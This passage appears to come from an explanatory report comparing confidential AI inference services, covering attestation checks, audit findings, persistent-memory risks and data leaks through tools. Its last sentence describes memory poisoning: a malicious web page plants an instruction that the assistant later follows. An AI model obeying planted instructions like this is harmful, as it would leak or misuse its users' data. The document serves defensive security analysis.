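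None of these services removes the need for trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware makers, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the organizations and systems that users still rely on.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the path of a request. The request first passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. The phone opens an encrypted session with a front-end server and checks the server's attestation. This server runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor and forwards the request to other servers and finally to a TPU. These machines verify each other before they exchange data.

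The phone therefore checks one machine and relies on it to check the rest. Tinfoil's router also checks the other machines, but its rules for accepting them are public. Google's servers compare each other's evidence with reference values that Google keeps internally, and a Google service issues the keys that identify approved servers. Someone who controlled those values could in principle admit an altered model server without changing anything the phone checks.

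The TPU servers run only attested software. Google considers their protection comparable to that of a TEE, but users depend on Google's word because it designs the TPU, the security chip that attests to it, and the service that checks the evidence. Users could become less dependent if the company adopts the 8tx, which TechRadar calls Google's first confidential TPU, for this AI service.

Google rules out human access to user data even in an emergency. Logs, monitoring data and memory dumps cannot leave the protected machines unless a policy allows it. For usage statistics, Google uses open-source software to combine data inside separate TEEs and sees only anonymous totals.

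Google publishes the hash of each new server program in a public ledger before the program handles traffic. Outsiders depend on auditors to learn what the program does, and Google lets those auditors examine the source code and binaries. NCC Group (2025) had ten consultants spend 100 person-days on the system between April and September 2025. They spent 20 of those days on the encrypted sessions and attestation, and another 44 on the relay, the log, the front-end server and the rules on outgoing connections, for which they reviewed only the configuration.

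The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who sent a request under certain conditions, and that Google rated the risk low because the system's many simultaneous users add noise. That noise is a reasonable defence against someone trying to identify a single request, but a weaker one against someone who watches one person for months, since noise tends to average out over many observations.

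In 2025 Google also promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from the phone and the server, and to add Private AI Compute to its bug bounty programme. By September 2026 it had published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*).

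### What a persistent memory adds to the risk

Private AI Compute originally erased everything when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that will keep a user's context across sessions and devices. Google says a user could, for example, start a conversation on a phone and resume it on a laptop, but it doesn't present such uses as available features.

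Each user will have a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the stored information, the device opens an encrypted channel to a TEE. Pogorelec explains that the TEE briefly decrypts the data in isolated memory, processes the request, saves any new context and encrypts everything again. The device presumably has to give the TEE a key temporarily, so Google's claim that only devices hold the keys would be strictly true only between requests.

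This arrangement protects stored data well against theft and court orders. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Under a similar order, Google could hand over the databases but could not decrypt them if the keys exist only on users' devices.

A break-in to the TEE is more serious, however, when the service keeps a memory of past requests. An attacker who controls the machine during one request to a stateless service can read that request. If the service has a memory, the attacker can also read whatever the machine decrypts to answer the request. For someone who has sent ten requests a day for two years, that could include details from 7,300 earlier requests. The damage depends on whether the TEE decrypts the whole database or only the relevant entries.

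Stored data also gives attackers more time, because they can copy an encrypted database and wait until they obtain the key, perhaps from a stolen phone. Deletion is harder to guarantee too, because an old copy of the database remains readable with the old key. A dishonest host could also restore deleted entries by supplying an old copy, unless the software checks that it has the latest version.

Persistent memory also makes anonymity harder. Private AI Compute uses anonymous tokens so that a user's identity never accompanies a request. But the server has to open the right database, which is the same one for each of that user's requests. Google can give the database a random label instead of a name, but an attacker who links the label to a person once could recognise that person's later requests.

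Trail of Bits lists an audit of the memory dated September 2026, so Google had outside reviewers examine it before release.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta cannot read them, but a large AI model in the cloud needs the plain text to summarise them. Private Processing handles that text inside AMD confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. WhatsApp checks the server's attestation before sending anything, and uses anonymous credentials and OHTTP to hide who is making the request.

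Meta has opened the system to more outside scrutiny than most providers have. NCC Group's *Reports* lists its 2025 report on the message summaries. Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks on the audit mentioned earlier, and its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists all 28 findings.

Several serious flaws were in the checks themselves. The software did not verify the GPU's attestation, so a prompt could have gone to an unprotected GPU. It accepted the firmware version a processor reported without checking it against the processor's certificate, so outdated firmware could have passed as current. The evidence did not show that a machine belonged to Meta. It also did not show that a report was recent, so an attacker who had once stolen a connection key could have kept using it with the old report.

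Other flaws let the host influence a machine that still passed attestation. The virtual machine loaded some settings after measurement, including one that makes Linux programs load a chosen library before their own code. Trail of Bits found that a dishonest host could use that setting to run its own code inside the TEE.

According to jer and extro, Meta fixed the worst flaws before launch and now produces a new attestation report for every connection, which includes a random value from the TLS handshake. This prevents the reuse of old reports but not the relay attack described earlier.

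Two other findings concerned anonymity. Meta could have identified users by changing the keys for the credentials or for OHTTP, for instance by giving one person a unique key. Auditors rated both findings medium risk. They also noted that the transparency log depended on one honest party and that outsiders could not reproduce the software image.

### Who has to run the check

Apple, Google and Meta write both the program on the user's device and the software on the server. They can make the device refuse to send data to an unverified server, so users get the protection without knowing what attestation is. Researchers can inspect the device's program on behalf of everyone who uses it.

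A business usually sends requests from its own code over an ordinary TLS connection. To verify the server, its developers have to install the provider's client or a proxy, keep the list of approved measurements up to date and decide what should happen when a check fails. If they skip this work, the service returns the same answers, so they get no sign that the check is missing. A reseller may also prevent the check, as happened with most of Phala's traffic.

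It is also harder for business services to hide who sent a request, because they normally bill each request to an account. An attacker inside such a service may be able to pick out a particular company's requests. Smaller consumer services can have the same problem. jer and extro acknowledge that no relay hides the network addresses of Solstone's users, and that Solstone's service portal receives a user's credential on each connection.

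### Cohere's Model Vault

Model Vault gives each business customer its own deployment of Cohere's models. Its Encrypted tier launched on 16 September 2026 at the same price as the ordinary version. It combines a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode.

A dedicated deployment avoids leaks between customers through shared caches. But it makes each customer easier to target, because an attacker who wants one company's prompts only has to find that company's machines.

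In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Manoj Govindassamy, who leads model serving at Cohere, told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A report that arrives with the answer, like Phala's receipts, comes too late to protect the prompt. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* confirms that a customer can check the evidence before sending data, as the proxy described earlier does, but the customer has to set up that check.

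Cohere registers its approved hardware and software values with Intel's verification service, which checks each machine against them. Cohere plans to publish the source code of the full serving system so that independent auditors can look for logging and leaks. Until it does, customers have to trust Cohere about what the approved software does.

### Tinfoil

Tinfoil, an independent provider, has published the source code for its service. Its client automatically verifies the router before sending a prompt, so a business customer who uses the client gets much the same protection as an iPhone user.

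Tinfoil's customers can also read more of the source code than PCC's users can. Apple has the advantage in hardware because it inspects its own servers, while Tinfoil inherits the weaknesses of other companies' chips.

jer and extro compared Tinfoil with Apple, Meta, their own Solstone and another provider, Privatemode. All five tie the customer's connection to a key named in the attestation evidence. Tinfoil, Apple and Privatemode stop there, whereas Solstone adds a second signed statement about the live connection. That makes it harder for a thief with a stolen key to impersonate the machine. The comparison comes from a competitor that chose the criteria, but it counts Solstone as ahead on only two of them and marks missing information as "not found" rather than "no".

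### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The service keeps prompts and responses encrypted except inside isolated hardware, and OpenAI says customers can independently verify that hardware's security.

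OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. 凤凰网 reports that the company has not announced a price. The public descriptions do not establish which measurements a customer can check or whether outsiders can inspect the software, so it is too early to compare Private Inference with PCC or Tinfoil.

Customers will also need to know how it works with Private Safety Processing, because a bug in the software that saves selected exchanges could leak text from an otherwise sealed machine.

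### Anthropic's trusted virtual machines

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that protects the company's model weights as well as its users' prompts. Anthropic called it a sketch of early research and did not commit to a product.

In this design, an API server decrypts the request, converts it into tokens and encrypts it again. An inference server then passes the encrypted request to a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the request, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the result before returning it.

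Most of the inference server's code never handles readable data, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. They can't change the programs that run on the accelerator as freely, because the loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which first checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's machine has proved that it runs approved software with debugging disabled.

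The design protects weights better than prompts. Anthropic can store the weights encrypted and decrypt them only in the loader. The API server has to read every prompt, and the description does not cover that server's security. Anthropic also relies on its cloud hosts to secure the hypervisor and the data centre, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet mature.

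The accompanying white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), compares three places to keep the key that decrypts the model weights. A cloud host's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids that risk but is difficult to build securely. The third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there, which the research organisation RAND effectively requires for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

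Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to audit the source code and confirm that it matches the running program. A user who cannot do this has to trust the model's owner. Review by Anthropic's own engineers does not meet that standard, but Anthropic is also considering independent key servers, whose operators would check the code themselves before releasing keys.

Anthropic may also limit how fast data can leave servers that hold readable weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, giving the company time to notice. The limit would do almost nothing to protect users' privacy, because a thief could copy an eight-kilobyte prompt in eight milliseconds. Another possible safeguard would require a safety classifier's signature before the model could run.

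### Leaks through tools and connected applications

Many AI services now let a model search the web or use other applications, such as a calendar or a company's file store. To do so, the model has to send data out of the protected area.

Suppose a user pastes in a hospital letter and asks whether a new drug is safe with alcohol. The model might search for the drug together with the patient's age and diagnosis, and the search company could keep that query. The user may have some anonymity if the search company sees only the AI service's network address. The user has no anonymity with a connected calendar, because the model has to use the user's own account.

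Of the large services, Google's addresses this risk most directly. Private AI Compute blocks outgoing data by default and lets user data leave only through "explicit user intent or action". This should stop a program from contacting an unknown server unprompted. But a request for a web search could count as intent, even if the user does not expect the query to include a diagnosis.

Solstone's server image has no such exit, because jer and extro built it to send a user's data nowhere else. This is practical for software that organises a journal but not for a general assistant. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count data from connected tools among the data a confidential system should protect, and they want users to be able to audit where their data goes. Their reference design makes such an audit easier by giving the TEE only one predefined channel to the outside.

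Apple moved some PCC work to Google Cloud partly to support AI agents that use tools, but its June announcement doesn't describe any specific limit on what those tools may receive. Cohere's and OpenAI's assurances, as Kerner and Faisal report them, cover the path between the customer and the model, but not what happens when the model contacts another company.

A provider could run the search index inside the TEE, or show users each outgoing query and ask for approval. Frequent requests would become tiresome, and many people would approve them without reading. The choice matters more for an assistant with a memory, because a single search could reveal something the user mentioned months earlier. A malicious web page could also plant an instruction in that memory, and the assistant might follow it in a later, unrelated conversation.
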